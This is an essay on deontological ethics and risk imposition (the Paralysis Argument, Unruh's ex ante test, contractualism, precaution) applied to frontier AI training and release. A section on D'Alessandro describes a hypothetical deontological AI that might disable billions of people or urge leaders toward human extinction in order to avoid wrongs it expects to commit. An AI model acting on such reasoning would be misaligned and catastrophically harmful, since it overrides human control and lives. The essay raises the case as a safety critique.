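Parfit was uneasy about bringing this dispute into politics. He says, in a passage that Jonathan Hoffmann quotes in *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*, that he would be tempted to suppress the argument because he did not want people to care less about the remote effects of their policies. Governments can often avoid the question honestly by justifying a policy through its effects on people already alive. A ministry can defend a safety test for frontier AI by pointing to the living people whom an untested model might kill. But if it asks citizens to accept lower incomes so that a million people, different from those who would otherwise have existed,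 reach 80 in 2226, it needs an argument about what citizens owe to people whose identities depend on what those citizens decide.

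## Would a duty not to harm future people forbid almost everything?

If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it harms a child a century later, they could have prevented the harm by burying the glass. Most other acts will also lead to harm in the distant future, but no amount of care would prevent it. This is the basis of MacAskill and Mogensen's Paralysis Argument, which they circulated as a working paper in 2019 and published in 2021. They contend that anyone who gives extra weight to the duty not to harm must conclude that people should do as little as possible.

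In the published version of their paper, MacAskill and Mogensen call the conclusion that people should sit still absurd. They use it to cast doubt on two principles that deontologists usually accept, the doctrine of doing and allowing and the harm-benefit asymmetry. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results.

Howard Nye had published a similar argument in 2014. Kagan and others had already pointed out that an absolute ban on harming innocent people would forbid almost every act if it also covered risks of harm, since almost any act might harm someone. Nye argued that the remote effects of everyday acts also undermine the milder view that harming people can be justified, but is much harder to justify than failing to help them.

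### A drive to the supermarket

The argument starts with someone driving to the supermarket to buy milk. The car slightly delays other people on the road, and if one of them conceives a child later that day, it will probably be a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception once it has altered 700,000 days in total, across however many people's lives. One drive may well alter fewer days than that, but it still carries a significant risk of changing a conception, and a small disturbance to someone's day is likely to affect their next day as well.

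The new child grows up, drives, and has children. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal one. Once the trip for milk has led to a few hundred drivers who would not otherwise have existed, it has probably led to a fatal crash. It has probably prevented some crashes too, because the people who would have existed instead would also have had accidents. MacAskill and Mogensen think both totals may eventually reach the thousands, or even the millions.

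MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to a gamble with the Dice of Fortuna, an enchanted pair of dice in a sealed box. Nobody knows how many sides the dice have. A roll below the average saves someone's life, and a roll at or above the average kills someone. Whoever shakes the box gets $1. MacAskill and Mogensen think deontologists must refuse to roll, because neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing someone. The drive is much the same gamble, except that the driver gets groceries instead of $1.

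If the driver stays at home, other people will die in other crashes, but she will only have allowed their deaths. Suppose each choice leads to 1,000 early deaths and 1,000 rescues. Letting someone die counts as -1 and a rescue as +1. Killing has to count as worse than allowing five deaths, or the rescuers in Foot's jeep would be permitted to drive over the trapped man to save five people, so let it count as -6. Driving then scores -5,000 and staying at home scores 0.

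In this calculation, the driver gets no more credit for bringing about a rescue than for allowing one. If rescues she brought about counted as +6, driving would also score 0, and the argument would fail. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which someone has the only vial of a drug. She can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. If her own rescue counted as +6 and the five she allowed counted as +5 in total, she should use the drug herself to save the one, which is clearly wrong.

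Doing something more valuable than buying milk doesn't help either. If the driver saves a drowning child, she becomes partly responsible for everything the child and its descendants go on to do. Their actions may cause unforeseen deaths that far outnumber the one she prevented. She can't even retreat to a bomb shelter in Utah and live there as she pleases, since buying the shelter and travelling to it would affect other people.

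### Six ways to resist the conclusion

MacAskill and Mogensen consider six objections. One draws on James Lenman's view that people should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. But it is hard to say what counts as foreseeable. If only certain effects counted, reckless driving would be permitted. A fixed minimum probability doesn't work either. Suppose a woman is about to press a button for a small reward, believing that the chance of its killing one person is just below the cut-off. If she then learns that it would kill a million people with the same probability, she should clearly think again. A sensible cut-off must therefore fall as the possible harm grows, and the possible harm from the drive is very large.

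Another objection is that the driver does not do the later harms, because other people's choices come between his drive and those harms. A motorist who kills someone in 2150 is responsible for that death. But when a trader sells weapons to a murderous dictator, the harm also depends on someone else's choices, and most people think the trader should refuse the sale even if a competitor would make it instead.

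A related worry is that the causal chain is so long that some link in it would surely fail Woollard's test for doing harm. On her account, someone does harm only if every link between her behaviour and the harm is a suitably substantial fact, which usually means a fact about what is the case rather than what is absent. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with a box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. Pressing a button on the box will leave the person in the middle of the front row dead, and anyone who presses it kills that person, however convoluted the machinery. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because pressing the button makes a particular person's death more likely, while the drive does not seem to make any particular person's death more likely.

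The non-identity problem might also limit the harm, because eventually everyone the trip affects will owe their existence to it, so it will have left none of them worse off. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that many deontologists reject the account of harm behind this objection. They also expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the trip. Until then, drivers who exist because of the trip will crash into people who would have existed anyway.

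Staying still may also count as doing harm, as with the man who finds himself sitting on someone's chest. Bennett's theory would make this problem general. On his view, someone makes an outcome happen, rather than merely allowing it, if only a small share of the ways she could have moved would have led to it. Keeping perfectly still is one very specific way to behave, so she would be making happen any future that depended on it. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt the theory because of a case of Quinn's. If Henry stays still in a sealed room, the net he is holding will catch five falling people, but dust will also settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. It seems permissible for Henry to stay still, which suggests that he would not be killing Bill in the ordinary sense. MacAskill and Mogensen are not sure that stillness is the way to avoid doing harm, but if it isn't,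 they suspect the alternative is nearly as bleak, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan.

The remaining objection appeals to ex ante risk. For any present or future person, the drive is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, and the driver gets her milk, so nobody seems to have grounds to complain in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with Kamm's example of a community considering buying an ambulance whose AI system would stop it from braking for a pedestrian whenever running him over would save a greater number of patients inside. Everyone's chance of survival may go up, because anyone might become a patient, but buying the ambulance still seems wrong. They conclude that an act can improve everyone's prospects and still violate the constraint against doing harm.

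### A duty to work for the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way to avoid forbidding almost everything is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. Deontologists can accept some harm for the sake of a much larger benefit. The benefit of saving one child is too small to outweigh centuries of unforeseen deaths, but the benefit of lowering the risk of human extinction might be large enough. A researcher trying to prevent an engineered pandemic might therefore be allowed to drive to her laboratory.

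Someone bound by this duty could not drive to the cinema unless the film somehow helped with her work for future generations. As MacAskill and Mogensen put it, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". The negative duty would become a positive one in practice, because people could avoid wrongful harm only by spending their lives helping future generations. Deontologists could no longer object, as they often do, that consequentialism demands too much. Southan notes in *Summary*, a short guide to the argument, that this will not console people who liked deontology because it left them free to live their own lives.

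The way out may not be available. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more likely. If harms weigh far more than benefits, the chance of such suffering could outweigh the chance of a very good future, and the researcher would also have to stay at home. This objection is strong against work that simply prolongs humanity's survival, but weaker against work that makes a long future less likely to go badly.

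The post also questions whether deontologists give harm enough extra weight for the argument to work. Having a child changes the future as unpredictably as delaying a stranger who is about to have one, and most deontologists think having children is permissible. They may believe that the benefits of creating people greatly exceed the harms. If a typical new life and its effects brought ten units of benefit for every unit of harm, giving harms six times the weight of benefits would not make the act wrong.

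### Chappell on intention and salience

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell asks whether deontologists could avoid paralysis with a smaller change to their views. A colleague, David O'Brien, had suggested the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm is harder to justify when someone intends it or uses it as a means than when they merely foresee it. The driver doesn't intend anyone's death, and she doesn't need a crash in 2150 to get her milk. If special constraints apply only to harms that people intend or use as a means, she may go to the supermarket.

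However, this gives up much that deontologists want to keep. The trapped man's death would not help Foot's rescuers reach the five people, so it too would be a side effect, and deontologists would need another reason to forbid driving over him. Chappell adds that Nye had already criticised the appeal to double effect by comparing small harms used as a means with larger harms that are side effects.

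Chappell suspects that intuitions about constraints mostly depend on how salient a harm is. People give great weight to harming a victim they can see or touch, and very little to harming an unknown person in the distant future. If salience is a poor reason for treating harms differently, he thinks, constraints against salient harms may be no better founded than constraints against remote ones. But salience can't be the whole explanation, because what Parfit's lazy technician does seems seriously wrong even though he will never see the people whom the nuclear waste injures two centuries later.

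### Unruh's test

Unruh gives a better explanation of the difference between the technician and the driver. She first suggests that the constraint against doing harm covers only proximate harms, which either follow directly from an act or are reasonably foreseeable. When a motorist hits a pedestrian, the motorist's parents have contributed to the accident, and so has the neighbour who delayed her with a chat, but they do not seem to have done the harm. Likewise, a woman who gives birth to a future poisoner does not harm his victims.

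Unruh argues that this does not clear the driver, though it may seem to. The driver can't foresee who will die or how, but if she understands the long-run effects of her acts, she can foresee that people will die. Unruh compares her to someone who could tip an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue. That person can't predict any particular poisoning, but the constraint still gives her a reason not to tip the chemical in.

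Unruh also considers a permission to take everyday risks, which she bases on Woollard's idea of imposition. If people could do only what was certain to harm nobody, they could not use an oven or play sport, and their bodies would hardly be their own. They may therefore impose small risks when a ban would restrict their freedom too much. A person who enjoys dropping stones from a balcony has no such permission, because giving up the hobby would not be a great sacrifice. The driver would lose a great deal if she could never drive or do anything else with unpredictable effects. But the permission covers only small risks, and her trip is almost certain to lead to deaths eventually. Even if the permission outweighed some of that harm, people might have to do much less than they do now.

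In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) argues that if an act raises nobody's ex ante risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall, she endangers the drivers below. If a rock is already there and she swaps it for an identical one, the new rock may fall at a different moment and hit a different car, but she has not raised anyone's risk. Unruh thinks the drive to the supermarket is like the swap, because it is as likely to save a given person 200 years from now as to kill her. The technician fails this test because his neglect makes a leak more likely, which raises the risk to everyone who will live near the tank.

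An example about vaccines supports Unruh's view. An officer running an emergency vaccination programme can use vials from either of two stores. Some vials in each are contaminated, and there is no time to test them. Using the second store would involve slightly less paperwork and would not change anyone's chance of getting a contaminated vial, though different people would fall ill. The officer seems free to use it. Unruh accepts that those who fall ill may have a claim to compensation, but thinks this does not show that the officer should have chosen the first store.

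Unruh must still explain what is wrong with Kamm's ambulance, which improves everyone's chance of survival. She answers that the constraint applies to each kind of harm separately. The ambulance makes people more likely to be run over and killed by it, and the better care they receive in other accidents does not offset that risk. Similarly, a company whose product raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another is still accountable for the first risk. The case would be different if a town bought an extra ambulance and trained its drivers so that ambulances caused no more accidents than before.

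This answer depends on how finely people divide harms into kinds. If dying under an ambulance and dying in a car crash count as the same kind of harm, buying Kamm's ambulance could pass the test, so Unruh has to argue that they are different kinds. Her view may also permit rolling the Dice of Fortuna for a dollar, if the odds are even and all the victims and beneficiaries are picked at random from the same population. That implication is uncomfortable, but intuitions about the dice may not be reliable. With two ordinary six-sided dice, 21 of the 36 possible rolls would cause a death, because a seven counts as a death, and people may be reluctant to roll partly because they sense that the odds are bad. Unruh's test is still the most convincing of these replies, because it permits ordinary life without permitting people to poison wells.

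### Is training a frontier model like driving to the supermarket?

Neither Unruh nor MacAskill and Mogensen discuss training AI models, so we can only infer what their arguments imply about it. Some effects of a frontier training run (the long computation that produces a new model) are like those of the drive. The engineers commute to work, the data centre changes local traffic, and different children are born as a result. Nobody can say whether all this will cause more deaths than it prevents. On Unruh's test, these effects give the company no special reason to stop.

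The run may also have effects that the company can describe in advance. If it expects the model to help some customers make poisons, it knows that the run makes a particular kind of harm more likely, even though it can't name a victim. In this respect, the run is closer to tipping a chemical into a well. Suppose the run raises each living person's risk of dying from poison by one in a million. In a world of eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and the constraint against doing harm applies with its usual extra weight.

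On Unruh's view, the prospect that the same model will help to cure diseases may help to justify the run, but it does not remove the reason against it, just as a lower risk of one cancer does not cancel a higher risk of another. Filters that block requests for poisons are more like the training for ambulance drivers, because they reduce the same risk that the model creates. If they brought everyone's risk of poisoning back to its earlier level, this reason against the run would disappear. Unruh's permission for everyday risks does little to help the company, since nobody loses control of their own body when a company postpones a training run.

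The best objection to this reasoning is that somebody else would train an equally dangerous model anyway. If a rival is about to do so, but will not if this company goes first, the company's training run is like swapping one rock for another. It raises nobody's risk, so by Unruh's own test the reason against it is much weaker. A careful company could also claim that it is reducing the risk, because its model would be less dangerous than the rival's.

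MacAskill and Mogensen's arms trader is in this position, and selling the weapons still seems wrong. Unruh discusses a similar case, in which someone shoots a victim whom another person would otherwise have shot. She suggests that the shooting seems wrong partly because the shooter can never rule out that the victim would have escaped. A company has at least as much reason for doubt, since its rival might run out of money or find a safer design. If there is a 90% chance that the rival would have created exactly the same danger, the training run still adds a tenth of the risk, or 800 expected deaths in the example. And if the rival goes ahead regardless, there may be two dangerous models instead of one. So the objection can greatly weaken the reason against a training run, but only if the company has good evidence that its model will replace one at least as dangerous.

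### An AI that tries to avoid doing harm

D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI system with a strong moral principle against harming people need not be safe. Such a principle looks like an obvious choice to include if, as some researchers hope, AI systems can be made safe by giving them moral principles. He thinks Unruh's reply to the Paralysis Argument is correct, but he worries that an AI might reason from similar premises to the conclusion that people should not have children.

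Everyone who is born will feel some pain and some pleasure. If causing pain counts as harming and causing pleasure counts as benefiting, an AI that gives harms much more weight than benefits may judge that having a child is wrong unless the child's pleasures will far exceed her pains. Unruh's test does not clearly rule out this reasoning, because conceiving someone creates a risk of pain that would not exist if she were never conceived.

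Most deontologists would not want the AI to kill people to stop them from having children. They think each agent should avoid doing wrong itself, even if others will do more wrong as a result. But the AI might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds, and it would regard its own help as an enormous wrong. D'Alessandro warns that if it aimed to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might disable about ten billion people now to avoid helping to create a hundred billion trillion later. An AI that refused to do any wrong along the way might still try to persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should die out.

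Researchers have already written similar principles for AI systems. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent" that gives causing harm more moral weight than allowing it. One article forbids the agent to violate moral constraints even to prevent similar or greater violations by others. That rules out killing parents to stop them from having children, but it doesn't explicitly cover D'Alessandro's more violent scenario, which starts from wrongs that the AI expects to commit itself.

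The scenario requires an AI capable of overpowering humanity and a chain of assumptions that few human deontologists would accept. D'Alessandro argues that people usually abandon a moral theory when it seems to recommend catastrophe, but developers can't rely on an AI to do the same. He would therefore put safety before morality when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because nobody can reverse human extinction if the AI's principles turn out to be mistaken.

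If an absolute rule against dangerous acts were added, an AI could do almost nothing, because almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm. A rule that forbade only acts above a certain level of risk would avoid this problem, but the level would be arbitrary. The rule would also need to rank the acts it forbids, so that an AI forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction would choose the thousand deaths. D'Alessandro also considers reducing the extra weight on harms, perhaps so that they count twice as much as equal benefits. That could make having children permissible again, but the closer the weights come to being equal, the more the AI would reason like a consequentialist.

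## How much risk may be imposed on others?

Anyone who drives a car, fries an egg in a block of flats or visits a friend while coming down with a cold puts others at some risk. A duty not to harm therefore needs an account of which risks people may impose on each other, including risks that never lead to harm.

### When nobody gets hurt

Suppose a driver speeds over a crossing with her eyes shut and happens to miss everyone on it. Most people think she has wronged the pedestrians, even if none of them noticed the car. Explaining how she wronged them is harder, since she hurt no one.

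The driver may have wronged people by gambling with their lives for no good reason. An ambulance driver who took a small risk to save a patient might have wronged nobody. A weaker explanation is that the risk itself harmed people. Claire Finkelstein argues that people prefer not to be in danger, so exposing them to it makes them worse off whatever happens next. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk with laying a trap, which takes away a safe place to step even if nobody falls in. But a baby in a pram has no preferences about road safety and no plans for where to walk, and the driver seems to have wronged the baby as much as anyone. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry is probably right that imposing a risk of physical harm is not a form of harm in itself.

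If so, a lucky outcome does not excuse whoever imposed the risk. A company that released a model it believed had a 5% chance of killing everyone would have wronged people even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Nobody can have a right against every risk, though. Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates rights. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, treats this as the central problem for rights-based theories. If any chance is enough, frying an egg violates the neighbours' rights, because it could start a fire. But if the harm must be certain, almost nobody ever violates a right, because, as Barbara Fried points out, even a gun held to someone's head could misfire. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) proposes principles that weigh the rights of the people at risk against the rights of those who impose the risk. This seems to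 be the right approach, but it does not give a number for how much risk is acceptable.

Regulators sometimes set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the limits for the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and use these as a proxy for how likely and how severe the harm would be.

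### Expected harm and individual complaints

The simplest way to judge a risk is to multiply the chance of each harm by its size and compare the total with the expected benefits. This makes any two policies comparable, but it ignores who bears the risk and who gains. *Risk Ethics* notes that, under this method, a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another, and endangering someone else is morally no different from endangering oneself. But a climber who may accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of death to reach a summit may not force her porter to take the same risk to get her a photograph, however much she would enjoy having it.

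Contractualism instead requires a policy to be justifiable to each person it affects, so in T. M. Scanlon's version, many small complaints cannot outweigh one large one. When a policy's effects are uncertain, contractualists must also decide whether to compare people's complaints before or after those effects are known.

Frick compares people's prospects before the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand would die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the safe one a value of 8. Frick would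 choose the risky vaccine, because officials could truthfully tell every child's parents, including those whose child died, that it had been the best choice for that child.

Comparing complaints after the outcomes are known leads to the opposite verdict. At least one child will almost certainly die from the risky vaccine, and her complaint is much stronger than that of a child with a paralysed leg. The officials must therefore choose the vaccine that leaves a million children with a paralysed leg, which seems far too cautious. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) observes that if actual outcomes can ground objections, the risks that most public policy creates become difficult to justify. For example, nearly every new motorway will kill someone. But if only prospects count, it becomes unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

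Rüger argues that Frick's test fails on its own terms. A villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, one of them weaker than the rest. A bystander must let him shoot either at the weak box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, which will leave those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak box. Shooting at that box then gives each hostage an expected well-being of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52, so on Frick's test the bystander should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change whom the bystander saves, and it is hard to disagree. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that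 the test also makes it difficult to explain why anyone owes compensation to people harmed by a permissible risk.

In another of Frick's cases, which bears more directly on AI, a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred future miners. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because no future miner's complaint about 2 percentage points of added risk is as strong as Jones's complaint about certain death. With a thousand future miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average. Frick admits that his theory is then too extreme on its own and must be combined with other principles, such as a concern for the total loss of life.

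AI could produce a much more lopsided case. Suppose that a model would cure one patient who will otherwise die this month, but releasing it would give everyone else a 1% chance of death. The patient's complaint against withholding the model is stronger than any one person's complaint against releasing it, even if imposing a risk counts three times as much as failing to remove one. Yet the release would kill 80 million people in expectation. Francis makes this kind of objection to Frick's approach, arguing that it gives too much priority to identified victims over statistical ones. Comparing complaints afterwards instead looks better if contractualists consider how likely it is that there will be victims, as Rüger suggests, or count both the harms and the risks people have to live with, as Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes. But a test that never adds people's complaints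 together is hard to accept when a risk falls on everyone alive.

Adding up the risks to individuals may still leave something out. Suppose a contaminated drug gives each of eight billion people an independent 1% chance of death, while an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Either way, each person's risk is 1% and the expected number of deaths is 80 million. If only actual victims can complain, the AI system looks better, because it will probably kill no one. Anyone who thinks the AI system is clearly the worse gamble must care about more than the deaths of living people, most obviously about future generations and the survival of humanity.

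### A taxi and a drawbridge

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge starts to rise ahead. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Writing in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Häggström compares the driver to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argues that Altman has even more reason for restraint, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, has not asked permission.

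The comparison is weaker on benefits. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens life by about five months on average. Accepting that for the sake of five minutes is absurd, but it might be worth it for a cure for cancer. Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5 might do far more good than the jump. So the taxi case shows that people should not take a large risk for a trivial gain, and the argument about AI has to depend on how large the risk is, who gains and whether anyone agreed to it.

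Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's lives. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead with the test. Their report, dated 1946, concluded that ignition was very unlikely but that further work was highly desirable. OpenAI similarly went ahead with GPT-4. Its technical report judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

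Some risks of catastrophe are too small to worry about. Häggström would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global disaster. A wrong turn in Sarajevo, for example, helped to start the First World War. He would object to a one-in-a-million chance, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

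Häggström still declines to say that this figure alone makes the release wrong. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, as in Pascal's wager, and decision theorists disagree about whether to trust such calculations. The difficulty gets worse if future people count. Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into 10 billion expected deaths. Some of his larger estimates, which assume that humanity will settle other galaxies or that minds will run on computers, turn even a 10⁻³⁰ risk into trillions of expected deaths. If such figures determined what is permissible, even crossing a street would be forbidden. Häggström has sympathy for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main concern of ethics, but he thinks the argument here doesn't need it, because the danger to people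 now alive is reason enough to act.

### The Faust parameter and repeated risks

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström treats this as the level of extinction risk below which Aaronson would let AI development continue. This reading is looser than Aaronson's definition, under which humanity gets all the answers in return.

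A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. That 2% is also the risk Aaronson would accept, and most of the people in danger may care much less than he does about quantum gravity. Like the climber, who may choose the odds for herself but not for the porter, he may accept the risk for himself but not for them. By September 2026, Aaronson was reporting in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and that he had been wrong to doubt that AI would be the greatest challenge facing civilisation. He did not revise his 2% figure, but since some of the answers have arrived without a catastrophe, the question now is how much more risk to accept for the rest.

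A limit of 2% is also much less strict than it sounds if it applies to each release separately. Häggström warns that if OpenAI may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, it may presumably do so again with GPT-6, and so may other companies with their own models. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. The chance that a catastrophe has happened is 18% after ten releases and first exceeds one half after 35, when it reaches 50.7%. To keep the total risk over 35 releases down to 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

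The risks from different releases are unlikely to be fully independent. At the other extreme, they might all depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether today's methods for controlling AI work at all. If there is a 2% chance that they don't, and the first release would reveal it, then surviving that release means the later ones are safe and the total risk stays at 2%. The truth is probably in between, because later models are more capable and can fail in ways that earlier ones could not. In either case, it makes more sense to limit the combined risk from all releases than to give each company a new allowance for each release.

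Common industry practice makes this harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many organisations judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds relative to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is whatever is already on the market, each release can add only a little risk while the total risk keeps rising.

### How far the estimates differ

Häggström judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that it is small before they release anything. Many researchers would give a lower figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle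 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Kauk asked 241 language models the same question in November 2026 and found much closer agreement. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are weak evidence about the risk itself because, as Kauk says, the models are probably repeating what people have written, including earlier surveys.

Individual researchers have given much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A forecasting tournament, by contrast, put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, and Kauk notes that the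 estimates of specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) differed by about a factor of ten.

Experts worry more widely about lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more if organisations and governments took no further measures. The average for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction.

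Even the moderate estimates are high by the standards of other industries. A 5% risk spread evenly over fifty years is about one in a thousand per year, ten times the level at which British regulators consider the risk from a nuclear plant unacceptable. For anyone who judges risks by expected harm, the mean of the researchers' answers is a better guide than the median. If every outcome they had in mind killed everyone, the median answer would imply 400 million expected deaths, and the mean 1.3 billion. But a limit of 2% cannot settle the matter, because some researchers believe the risk from AI is well below that limit and others believe it is more than thirty times the limit.

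### Who has agreed to the risk?

Consent can make it permissible to impose serious risks. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 2% chance of death if the patient understands the odds and agrees. Häggström considers whether AI companies need the same consent from everyone they endanger, and concludes that informed consent does not transfer easily from medicine. He draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that if each person could veto a project, no project that affects many people could go ahead. With anything less than a veto, individuals could not opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent.

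Häggström would settle for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject well. He says neither condition is met at present. Collective consent would be better than none, but the minority would not have agreed to the risk as a patient agrees to treatment by signing a consent form. If 70% of the world's people voted to accept the risk, 2.4 billion would face it against their will. A vote in the United States alone, where most of the leading companies are based, would leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

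Most everyday risks are acceptable without explicit consent because they are part of a fair exchange. Hansson has suggested elsewhere that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians put up with cars partly because they also ride in them, or at least eat food that lorries deliver. Frontier AI might meet this standard if its benefits reached nearly everyone. But if the gains go to shareholders in California, it does not meet the standard for a farmer who has never used a chatbot and is exposed to the same danger.

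People not yet conceived can neither consent nor take part in such an exchange, since they cannot impose risks on anyone alive today. Asking what they would agree to if they could is misleading for an extinction risk. Everyone born in 2150 will live in a world that survived the risk, and may be grateful that it was taken, while those whom a catastrophe would have prevented will never exist to object. The approval of future people is therefore guaranteed and cannot justify the risk. The question is more useful when a danger would leave people alive but badly off, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the most powerful AI systems, because those harmed would exist to object.

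### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

When people have not consented to a risk and its probability is disputed, many regulators turn to the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies this idea to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and limits it to cost-effective measures. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 contains a stronger form, under which activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Whether precaution is also a legal duty depends on the treaty and the court.

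The weak form of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute, but a government could not use it to decide whether to stop a training run. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, argues that the strong form gives no guidance either. Most decisions carry risks on every side, so a principle that forbids every poorly understood risk forbids action, inaction and everything in between. Releasing a medical model could lead to a disaster, but blocking it could leave people to die of diseases it would have helped to cure, and nobody fully understands either risk. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He does accept a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

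His objection is weaker against a company than against a government. It treats the risks of acting and of not acting alike, but under the doctrine of doing and allowing they differ morally. A company that holds back its model does not create the diseases, so a precautionary duty that covers only the risks of its own conduct requires it to wait and does not also forbid waiting. A government that bans the model cannot use this reply so easily, because it blocks help that someone else was ready to provide.

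Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, replies to such objections by restricting the principle to a few situations. He borrows from John Rawls the idea that it can be rational to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when three conditions hold. The decision makers must lack reliable information about probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that caution guarantees, and the options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the outcomes must be realistic, so that the principle doesn't require precautions against far-fetched scenarios.

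Frontier AI fits some of these conditions well. Estimates of the risk run from 0% to 70%, so we don't have reliable information about its probability. Extinction is unacceptable if any outcome is. The median AI researcher gives extinction or something similar a 5% chance, so the burden of proof is on anyone who says it isn't realistic.

The condition about gains is the most doubtful. A healthy person in a rich country might care little whether better AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, but someone with motor neurone disease could die waiting for it. The condition therefore probably fails for a permanent ban on advanced AI. It comes closer to holding for a short delay, or for a ban on one dangerous kind of system when safer ones could provide most of the same benefits.

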